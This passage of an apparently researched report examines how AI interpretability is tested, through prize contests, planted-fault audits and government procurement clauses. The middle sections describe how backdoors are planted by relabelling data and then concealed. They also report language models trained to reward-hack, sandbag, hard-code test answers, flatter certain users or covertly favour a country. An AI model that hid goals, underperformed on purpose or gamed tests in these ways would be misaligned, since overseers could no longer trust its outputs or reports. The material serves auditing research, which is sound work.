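FICO gave Duke a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award, after the company's experts had evaluated the entry. The main score did not count much of what Duke had built. Duke's website showed every step of the calculation, listed the factors that contributed most to a prediction and found similar past applicants. It also produced short summaries, such as one stating that the model had predicted a high risk for all 700 people who had an external risk estimate of 63 or less and were using at least 73% of their credit limit. The team cautioned that such a summary describes a pattern in the predictions, not how the model calculates them.

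NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* describes the runners-up, two undergraduates who worked with a computer science professor. They built an interactive tool for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for a black box to give a different answer.

When FICO announced the results, it said the winning teams had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable". This is an odd description of the contest, since the model that won first prize consisted of only six conditions. IBM's researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson in *AI Explainability 360*. They wrote that simple models people can read directly may be attractive to regulated industries, and that decision-makers may prefer them when time is short. The result fits the claim about regulated industries, but the claim about decision-makers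 goes further than the evidence, because FICO's test measured prediction and speed, not which model people would choose to work with.

We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* summarises an article about the Duke team and gives a third version, in which the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting a readable model. But IBM also submitted a readable model, which won. In its own entry, the Duke team wrote more cautiously that the guidelines did not necessarily ask for a readable model.

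IBM's entry met FICO's requirement, but the result shows only that data scientists could quickly predict the output of a very simple model, which is less than any of these accounts suggests. FICO's announcement does not give the teams' scores or the number of data scientists who took part, so outsiders cannot judge how close the contest was.

The result also does not show that the explanations would help loan officers or applicants. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360 uses FICO's data to give three groups different explanations. Data scientists see the rules of the whole model, loan officers see similar past applicants, and customers see which changes would have altered the decision.

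The external risk estimate shows why one explanation may not suit everyone. The rule is readable, but it depends on this estimate, which is itself a score that the data's documentation describes only as a "consolidated version of risk markers". A data scientist can apply the condition "at least 70" without knowing more. An applicant with an estimate of 65 learns that the number is too low, but not what produced it or how to raise it.

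A contest could deal with this by stating how deep an explanation must go. Banque de France's *Tech Sprint Summary Report* (2024) uses a four-level scale for depth. A first-level explanation covers what an algorithm is for and, broadly, how it works. An information sheet can be enough, with no analysis of the code or data. The third level calls for an approximation of how the algorithm works. If an organiser named the level and the intended reader in advance, entrants would know whether a summary was acceptable.

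### The Medicare agency's challenge

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) showed explanations to people much closer to the intended users. Its Artificial Intelligence Health Outcomes Challenge asked entrants to predict Medicare patients' health outcomes using the bills hospitals and doctors submitted for their care. In the first stage, entrants predicted unplanned admissions to hospitals and nursing facilities, and adverse events, within 30 days. The finalists also had to predict which patients would die within 12 months.

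CMS wanted entrants to explain these predictions to "front-line clinicians and patients" so that patients would receive suitable care, one of the objectives listed on the contest's official page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Health Outcomes Challenge*. Entrants also had to address biases that could worsen differences in health between groups.

More than 300 organisations applied. In October 2019 CMS chose 25 for the first stage, including IBM, the Mayo Clinic and the defence company Northrop Grumman. It chose seven finalists a year later, after a three-month pause for the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2021 it named ClosedLoop.ai, a health data company in Texas, as the winner and Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, as the runner-up. The prizes were up to $1 million for the winner, up to $230,000 for the runner-up and up to $60,000 for each finalist.

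The American Academy of Family Physicians, which also contributed to the prize money, judged the explanations in both stages. *Lessons Learned from the CMS Artificial Intelligence Health Outcomes Challenge* (Fowler and Gerber, 2021), by two CMS officials, reports that the academy evaluated how effectively entrants could explain their predictions to clinicians. The stated objective also included explaining them to patients, which the academy did not evaluate. Doctors can guess what a patient would understand, but the overly technical explanations in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues are a reason to check those guesses.

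Fowler and Gerber are also much more specific about accuracy than about explanation. They name three standard measures of accuracy, which are AUC, calibration and precision. Calibration checks whether about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the predicted event. Precision is the share of patients flagged by a model who have the event. For explanations, they report that several finalists designed excellent dashboards that presented predictions in an "understandable, useful, and trustworthy way", but they don't name a measure behind that judgment.

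A doctor's opinion is still worth having. Family doctors would notice if an explanation was unusable during a short appointment or relied on billing codes that meant nothing to them. Online workers would probably miss both problems. But people can prefer the less useful explanation, as they did in the food-photograph experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

In an invented example, a dashboard lists three recent emergency visits as the reason for a patient's high risk of admission. A panel of doctors may find this explanation clear and believable, but they cannot tell from the screen whether the model relied on those visits, or whether the explanation would help a doctor make a better decision. To find out, the organisers could have given each doctor 40 past cases, including some the model got wrong, and counted how many errors the doctor caught with and without the explanation.

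The FICO contest tested explanations objectively, but its formula left out the accuracy of the model. The CMS contest measured accuracy carefully but relied on judgement to assess explanations.

Organisers who score both accuracy and explanation must also decide how much each counts, and that choice can determine the winner. Suppose one team scores 90 out of 100 for accuracy and 50 for explanation, while another scores 80 for both. The first team wins by 82 to 80 if accuracy counts for 80% of the total, but the second wins by 80 to 74 if it counts for 60%. An organiser who wants to be sure of an interpretable winner could set a minimum score for explanation and compare accuracy only among the entries that reach it.

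Fowler and Gerber drew lessons mostly about the contest as a way to find ideas. They praised the range of applicants, the quality of the models and the partnership with outside organisations, and saw potential for CMS to run more competitions. They did not discuss whether the explanations had changed any doctor's decision. CMS had offered the prize for tools with "potential use" in its experiments with new ways to pay for and deliver care, so winning was not the same as passing an acceptance test for a system that the agency had agreed to buy.

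### Prizes for interpretability research

The best argument for prizes is that they bring in people and ideas an organiser would not have thought to look for. Two undergraduates came second in FICO's contest, and a company choosing a supplier in 2018 would probably not have shortlisted them. FICO also did not have to decide in advance whether the best answer was a better explanation of a black box or a model that needed no separate explanation. Entrants tried both, and the results gave Rudin a prominent example for her case against unnecessary black boxes.

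Prizes can also leave useful data behind. FICO's data became a common test for later research, including Duke's fuller comparison of models and IBM's tutorial. In the tutorial, a simplified version of IBM's method produces two rules that use only two variables and reach 69.7% accuracy. A longer model with 36 terms, which people can still read, reaches 72.6%. A lender can use these results to decide whether a gain of 2.9 percentage points justifies the more complex model.

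Losing entrants bear much of the cost of a prize contest. CMS paid only seven of the more than 300 organisations that prepared applications. This saves the sponsor money, but it favours entrants who can afford to work unpaid. A prize also ends when the sponsor announces the winner, whereas a working system has to keep meeting an interpretability requirement after every update to the model.

The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, which Senator Margaret Wood Hassan introduced in the US Senate on 3 December 2025, would pay for more such contests. The Department of Homeland Security would run prize competitions on the interpretability and adversarial robustness of AI systems in commercial or otherwise wide use. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone deliberately tries to mislead it. A May 2026 summary on congress.wiki shows no progress since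 the bill's introduction.

The bill would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. That is about six times what CMS offered in prizes for one contest, and it would have to cover two research subjects. The department would have 270 days after the bill became law to start the first competitions, which could have several phases and involve outside contractors. It would report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first competition, with recommendations for further action.

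The summary on congress.wiki also lists objections. The short timetable and the focus on widely used products could favour large companies over small research teams, and the government might pay for methods that never become practical.

The bill calls for defined evaluation criteria and consultation with experts, which would help only if the criteria measured the right thing. FICO's test would need changes to work for widely used AI systems, because a data scientist can predict a yes-or-no answer from 23 variables, but nobody can predict every sentence a chatbot will write. The department could ask a narrower question, such as whether the chatbot will refuse a particular request, and check people's predictions against what it does. It could also hide a fault in a model and reward the teams that find it, which would give the judges a known answer to score against.

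## An explanation that finds a planted fault

An organiser who plants a fault in a model knows what a good investigation should find. Investigators receive the model and a set of interpretability tools, and the evaluator counts how often they identify the fault. FICO's test could check only whether people predicted a model's outputs. With a planted fault, an evaluator can also check an explanation of what causes an output, because the organiser put the cause there.

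The usual planted fault is a trojan, also called a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one image classifier that researchers built for such tests, the trigger is a fork, and the network labels about 31% of photographs that contain one as "cicada".

### How the test works

The organiser plants the fault, usually by tampering with the training data. To create the cicada fault, researchers changed the labels of training photographs that happened to contain forks. The organiser then measures the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, because investigators might otherwise fail only because the fault never took hold. The organiser also confirms that the model still works on ordinary inputs, since poor performance alone might reveal the tampering.

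The next step is to conceal the fault. The investigators' test data must not contain the trigger, or they could find it by looking through the model's errors. A language model also needs extra training to keep it from revealing its planted behaviour, which it may otherwise describe when someone asks. Concealment limits the test to faults that ordinary checks would miss, which are the main reason to want interpretability tools.

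Groups with different tools study the same model for the same length of time, as does one group with no special tools. If that group finds the fault as often as the others, the tools did not help find it.

Finally, the evaluator scores hits and false alarms. An investigator who calls every model faulty will find every fault, so the test needs clean models too. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the models are faulty. Suppose a method flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of clean ones. If half the models in the test are faulty, nine out of ten flags are correct. But if 10 of every 1,000 models on the market are faulty, the method flags 9 of them along with 99 clean ones, and only one flag in twelve is correct.

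### Image classifiers and the SaTML competition

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley emoji. Four were changes to the style of the whole image, such as a jellybean texture. The other four were everyday objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. The tampering reduced the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

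The researchers first tried 16 feature-attribution tools on images that already contained a trigger, to see whether the tools would highlight it. This test was easier than real use, since someone looking for an unknown fault would not have such images. Even so, most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network.

Feature-synthesis tools can work without images of the trigger. They start from a class such as "cicada" and construct a picture that pushes the network towards that answer. If the picture looks like a fork, a person can guess that the trigger is a fork. The researchers tested nine of these methods, two of them new, on 1,000 people. A different group of 100 people saw the output of each method, and another 100 saw all nine outputs together. Participants chose the trigger for each of 12 trojans from eight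 options, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The best method reached 49%.

That figure became the record to beat in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The contest's website, hosted by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, listed a $4,000 prize for the best new method that beat the record. Entrants had six months to submit ten pictures or captions for each trojan, and the organisers then surveyed 100 people. The contest also offered $1,000 for identifying each of four other triggers, all everyday objects, that the organisers had kept secret.

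*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries that competed for the record and a fifth that took part only in the search for the secret triggers.

| Entrant | Method | Survey on the 12 known triggers | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Train an image generator to make patches that fool the network | First, above 49% | 4 of 4 |
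| Moore and colleagues | Reconstruct the trigger, then use other AI models to caption it and make it recognisable | Second, about 45% | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | List the concepts, in words, that most affect the network's answer | Third | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Build images that strongly suggest the class, with few assumptions about how they should look | Fourth | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | Search natural images for ones that fool the network | Did not compete | 1 of 4 |

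Only the winner beat the old record. The second entry's scores varied widely between types of planted fault, which its overall average obscures. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) includes the detailed scores because Moore's team also worked on the government programme that the report covers. On average, raters identified the pasted pictures 59% of the time, the everyday objects 63% of the time and the changes of style 12.5% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. Only 3% recognised the apple, which the method had described as a blue and green object in someone's hands. That is well below chance, so the explanation probably misled people.

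The competition's organisers concluded that current methods can help people discover triggers that are pasted pictures or everyday objects, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remains hard. They could not tell whether the tools had failed on the style triggers or whether those triggers were too strange for online workers to recognise.

The search for the secret triggers was harder in one way, because entrants had no list of options. Nicolson came third in the survey but found all four triggers. In the search, the tool's developer used it and could test new ideas about the trigger, while the survey's raters saw only a fixed set of captions. The same tool may therefore be more useful to a specialist than to a member of the public. The DARPA programme's managers similarly concluded that no explanation suits every user.

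Both entries that found every secret trigger also compared the faulty network with a clean one. A buyer who receives a single finished model may have nothing to compare it with. The competition's survey included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms. Raters knew that every question had a correct answer, whereas an inspector would first have to decide whether there was a fault.

### TrojAI: thousands of models, half of them clean

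The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, did test for false alarms. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020 and aimed to detect trojans in models from outside suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks that detect malicious files to language models with up to nine billion weights.

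In each round, research teams received some models labelled as clean or trojaned and used them to develop a detector. They submitted it as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran offline on hidden test models. NIST did not send these models to the teams because people might then have solved the problem by hand, and IARPA wanted automatic detection. TrojAI therefore excluded the human investigator, whose understanding was the point of the SaTML competition.

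A detector's output was a probability *p* that a model contained a trojan. NIST first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, on which lower is better:

penalty = −ln(*p*) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean

A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned receives a penalty of 2.3. If it gives the same model 0.999, the penalty is 6.9, although both answers wrongly identify the model as trojaned. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, which improved their scores without helping them tell the models apart. The programme eventually switched its main measure to AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones.

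AUC was better suited to comparing detectors, but a buyer still has to choose a threshold for rejecting models, and so decide how many clean models to turn away for each trojan caught.

Two approaches did best over the rounds. Weight analysis calculates statistics from a model's weights and looks for patterns that distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when teams had plenty of labelled examples. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would set off a hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues say it was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models.

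A perfect score on one set of planted faults is poor evidence of how a detector will do on a subtler set. In a language-model round in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.0, but NIST had used only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When testers later ran the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst were roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker trojans made much less difference, lowering the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

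Detectors also adapted badly to new kinds of model. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took substantial work. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could also disrupt a detector. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are inadequate for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

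From 2022, the programme also worked on removing trojans. It scored a repair by multiplying the proportional fall in the attack success rate by the proportion of ordinary performance that the model kept. For example, a repair that cuts attack success from 90% to 30% and accuracy from 80% to 76% scores (60/90) × (76/80) = 0.63. The best entry shown on a leaderboard for repairing language models scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of a sample program, so people who could find a fault could not necessarily remove it safely.

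Little of TrojAI's success at detection came from interpretability in the sense of human understanding. A classifier trained on weight statistics can flag a model without explaining what is wrong with it. Trigger inversion reconstructs triggers that a person can inspect, but they were often hard to recognise. Moore's team developed its SaTML entry to deal with this problem.

The test teams also tried two techniques for studying a network's internal activity. One was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into a large number of features, many of which people can name. The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with one trojaned to give the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They looked for features that responded to the trigger and used "talkative" as a harmless comparison. Some layers of the trojaned model showed a difference, but it also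 appeared with harmless inputs, so the researchers could not conclude they had found a feature for the trojan.

The second technique, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. On trojans in 40 language models, the best probe for each trojan had a median AUC of 0.993. But the researchers needed examples that already contained the correct trigger to train each probe, so these probes can detect when a known trojan has just become active but could not have discovered it.

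### Language models with hidden objectives

For language models, researchers have turned from triggers to broader hidden aims. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score its work instead of doing the work well. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

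Three out of four is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If each team had only an even chance of success, at least three would still succeed 31% of the time. A team also cannot repeat the exercise with the same model once it has learned the answer. Results depend on the fault as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, where access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

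In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the test thousands of times. They built versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other users normally.

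The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then made the models less likely to disclose the behaviour, using one of two methods. The milder method trained a model on replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger one also used replies that did reveal it, as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

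The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and a second AI model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each combination of target model and tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Planted behaviour found |
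|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated simulation of users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no knowledge of the model's internals. In text completion, the target continues text outside the usual chat format. In user simulation, the target writes the human's next message in a conversation. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply. In the automated versions, another AI model wrote many different prompts and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

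Five tools used the model's internals, and whether they helped depended on how the researchers had made the target model. On models trained on documents, with the milder concealment, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and by 3.8 points on those trained on conversations.

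Internal access helped in particular cases. In one version of a model with a planted bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts using chat alone. It found the bias in eight attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with automated prefilling, and in 15 with text completion. An evaluator who compared the sparse autoencoder only with ordinary chat would have missed that simpler methods worked better.

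The agent failed to use good evidence from some tools. For example, one model wrote programs that hard-coded the answers to test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool for encouraging honesty often led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

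These results therefore apply to a tool used by one investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. The results are also only indirect evidence about interpretability, since an AI agent's success does not establish that a person would understand the model. The scoring was also lenient. Every target had a planted behaviour, and an investigator with one correct guess and nine wrong ones received full credit. A company would probably judge that result more strictly if it had to follow up all ten guesses.

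### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The most serious objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues provide strong evidence for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Researchers often plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Minder and colleagues compared the internal activity of 33 fine-tuned models with that of the originals while both processed unrelated text. The difference alone revealed what the extra training had been about, and an AI agent that used it identified the subject much better than agents without access to the models' internals. Ordinary training covers many subjects and would leave fainter, more scattered traces.

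TrojAI's testers had noticed a similar problem. When all the models in a round came from one original, detectors could look for odd differences from it. The testers therefore trained models from scratch when they could, but they could not afford to do this for language models. The perfect scores of April 2024 were therefore on the kind of model most open to the objection.

One reply is that an easy test can still expose a bad tool. The SaTML organisers call trojan discovery a "basic sanity check", and buyers have no reason to expect a tool that fails under favourable conditions to do better under hard ones. On this view, buyers can learn more from the poor results of the 16 feature-attribution tools than from the winning entry's success. But Casper and colleagues were cautious about failures, because their 12 trojans did not cover every kind of fault and a tool that missed them might be good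 at finding something else.

Organisers can also make planted faults harder to find. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible while keeping the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training method. Averaged across tools, their agent found 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but only 22.2% in models trained on conversations with the stronger one. In the harder group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone. Organisers who tested only on the easier group would have picked tools that were useless or harmful on the harder one. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a natural fault, so a tool that does well on both deserves more confidence.

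Planted faults can be harder to find than accidental ones, because an attacker or organiser can hide them deliberately. Reese and colleagues note that trojans built with cryptographic methods are especially hard to detect, even in theory.

The best way to answer the objection would be to test whether tools that find planted faults also find natural ones. TrojAI provides some evidence that they can. Its detectors often flagged clean models, and some of those models had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, much as a network might learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger. The programme counted these alarms as errors because its answer key listed only planted faults. AuditBench has the same weakness, because an agent gets no credit for discovering a real problem left over from Llama's original training.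 To reward such discoveries, an evaluator has to check each unexpected report separately, for example by testing whether the suspected feature changes the model's output.

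## An explanation promised in a contract: public procurement

A buyer can run tests like these before paying for a system and refuse delivery if it fails. Governments have particular reason to do so, because if a government wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person cannot apply to another provider. Public procurement, the buying of goods and services by governments, gives officials several chances to demand interpretability, and the requirement can be lost at any of them.

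### Where the requirement drops out

A central office sets a policy on what agencies should require. An agency then publishes a tender, evaluates the bids, signs a contract, accepts the delivered system and, some years later, decides whether to renew.

A policy may not cover the system in question. US federal agencies must apply extra safeguards only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. Each agency decides which of its own systems qualify. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not classify its chat tool, VA GPT, as high-impact. *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, an opinion article by Timm, a lawyer who represents government contractors, reports that the department's inspector general found in June 2026 that its leaders had wrongly "equated use of AI chat tools to using a search engine". A month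 earlier, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general had found inadequate controls over approved uses of AI. These audits concern classification and controls, so they do not show whether staff could understand the systems' output.

Some tenders don't mention AI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid a 15% premium for a bidder that planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. A rival protested that the evaluation criteria didn't mention AI, but the Government Accountability Office found that the proposed use of AI was sufficiently connected to them. When a bidder proposes AI on its own initiative, the agency has had no occasion to write an interpretability requirement for it.

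State agencies often skip the tender and adopt a contract that another state has negotiated under a cooperative agreement. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, report that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in a national dataset came through one such scheme, NASPO ValuePoint. If the first state omits a requirement for explanations, dozens of others may adopt the same contract without it. They may also keep that contract for a long time, since contracts in the dataset lasted seven years on average. Kim and Kesari want shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal".

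### What the policies and clauses require

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its first memorandum on buying AI, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), gave agencies about ten weeks to bring existing contracts for AI that affected rights or safety into line with its risk rules. OMB replaced it in 2025 with memorandum M-25-22. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and requires an impact assessment for high-impact systems.

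M-25-22 provides for testing at a useful time, while suppliers are still competing. Agencies must test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" to understand their "capabilities and limitations". But a busy agency can decide that testing is impracticable, and one that does test can measure accuracy and speed without checking whether its staff understand the outputs.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It implements a presidential order that such models be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 for putting the memorandum into tenders and contracts. Buyers choose which "transparency requirements" suit the purchase, and bidders supply documents to show that they comply. According to the guidance,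 the amount of information available depends on how close the supplier is to the model's developer. The documents are meant to show whether a model is truthful and neutral, not how it reached an answer.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, came closer to requiring an explanation. Its contract clause GSAR 552.239-7001 mainly protects government data, but early versions also covered the model's reasoning. The March 2026 draft applied to systems that reason in steps, look up documents or act as agents. As Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) explains, such a system had to provide at least three things:

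- a summary of its intermediate actions and decision points
- its reasons for passing a request to one model instead of another
- the way it retrieved data, with direct links to the sources

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft still required the LLM to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output in a form the government could audit.

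Suppose a benefits officer asks a chatbot whether a veteran qualifies for a grant, and it answers no. The summary might describe how the chatbot retrieved the eligibility rules, compared them with the veteran's service dates and found that he had served three months too few. The officer can follow the links and check the rules, so source attribution is the easiest part of the requirement to test. Establishing that the chatbot relied on that comparison is much harder, because an LLM can write a plausible summary of reasoning it did not use.

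The June draft did let the government test other qualities, through automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the government did not have to disclose its benchmarks, test data or methods to suppliers. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because a supplier who knows them can prepare the model for them. But a supplier who doesn't know the method or the pass mark can't tell what standard it has agreed to meet.

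For the rest, GSA would have relied on paperwork. On request, a supplier would have had to provide existing documents on the LLM's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", but not source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes this exception to pressure from industry. A supplier could also have shown due diligence by getting a signed statement from the model's developer that the requirements had been implemented. Such statements deserve the same suspicion as the students' self-assessments in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

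The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before formally amending them. It operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the formal process, which will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still run automated assessments, may add "other factors" of its choosing, and may suspend use of an LLM at any time. Will does not mention the reasoning summary, so it is unclear whether that duty survived. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026),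 suppliers can demonstrate compliance by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting signed statements from them and documenting their own due diligence. These steps would not show that an official can understand an LLM's answer.

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI come closest to promising an explanation that a member of the public could use. The 2023 version requires a supplier to help the public body explain to an affected person how the system reached a particular result, including the key factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different outcome. An evaluator could test whether those changes alter the outcome by making them and running the system again. The clauses don't specify how well the person must understand the explanation, and the clauses are optional for public bodies. A 2025 revision aligned them with the EU's AI Act. Kim and Kesari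 call the clauses a proven template, but they cite no contract in which anyone tested an explanation supplied under them.

American states and cities also use disclosure forms. In California, bidders fill in STD 1000, a form for generative AI. San José's AI FactSheet, which Kim and Kesari want states to copy, covers training and test data, model characteristics, updates and performance. San José launched the GovAI Coalition, whose completed fact sheets Kuehnert and colleagues found so thin. For high-risk purchases, the city's privacy office also carries out an impact assessment, cybersecurity and privacy staff review the answers on the form, and testing and monitoring follow.

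| Instrument | What the supplier provides | What officials test |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Information for the agency's risk management | Capabilities and limitations of systems on offer, where practicable |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04, with the Pentagon's templates | Documents on truthfulness and neutrality | No test of explanations |
| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | A reasoning summary, documents and access for automated assessments | Bias, truthfulness, safety and ideological content |
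| EU model clauses, 2023 version | Help with explaining individual decisions, documents and access for audits | No test of whether people understand |
| San José's AI FactSheet | Documents | High-risk systems, after staff review the form |

None of these instruments sets a pass mark for an explanation. A central office has some excuse, because one clause may have to cover a translation tool, a medical chatbot and a fraud detector. The agency buying the system knows who will use it and for what, so it is much better placed to write the test.

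### What signed contracts contain

Few agencies appear to have done so. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% were boilerplate, such as clauses on who pays if a third party sues. Provisions on transparency made up 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%.

The transparency figure amounts to about 200 provisions, or slightly less than one per contract. Kim and Kesari's category includes audit rights and reporting duties, so far fewer clauses may promise an explanation. But a low percentage of provisions does not by itself make a contract weak, because every contract needs a good deal of boilerplate, and one well-written acceptance test would count as only one of the 17 or 18 provisions in an average contract. The percentages also do not show how many contracts had no transparency provision.

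Kim and Kesari's main example of the harm that can follow is MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Neither the MiDAS contract nor the ten-year, roughly $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits.

Better explanations might have helped people contest MiDAS's accusations. But the state could have discovered that most of the accusations were false without understanding the system, by having staff investigate a few hundred at random. MiDAS is therefore stronger evidence for performance audits than for interpretability clauses. Explanations matter more once officials know that a system makes errors and have to work out which decisions to overturn.

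### When the supplier keeps the method secret

Officials cannot pass on an explanation that they never obtained. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested this for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) by filing 42 public-records requests in 23 states about six kinds of predictive software, including tools for policing, bail and child welfare. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm, with the variables and their weights, and substantial detail about how it was developed.

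Trade secrecy was one reason for the poor response. Brauneis and Goodman also found that agencies had not created suitable records or had not insisted that contractors disclose enough. Changing trade secret law would not solve either problem, because an agency cannot release records it never created or obtained.

Houston's school district bought software from SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it treated low scores as grounds for ending a teacher's employment. SAS kept the method secret. The district did not check the scores itself, and teachers could not reproduce their own. Teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge ruled that their claim could go to trial, because they could lose their jobs over scores they had no meaningful way to verify.

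The judge did not think SAS had to give up its trade secrets. If secret scores denied teachers a fair process, the remedy was for the district, which had chosen the product, to stop using them for dismissals. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. It could have avoided the dispute by making verification a condition of the purchase.

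Kim and Kesari describe two similar cases involving benefits. An Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating them, saying it was a supplier's trade secret. Arkansas could not explain the details of a model that determined people's Medicaid benefits. A contract giving the Idaho agency the right to publish the formula would have removed the obstacle there. That right would have been little help in Arkansas, where officials could not explain the model themselves. They also needed someone to teach staff how the model worked, or a simpler model.

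### The suppliers' case

Suppliers have a reasonable case against some of these requirements. A company that has spent years developing a model does not want a competitor to obtain it through a public-records request. In addition, many suppliers sell products built on another company's LLM and know little more about how it works than the government does.

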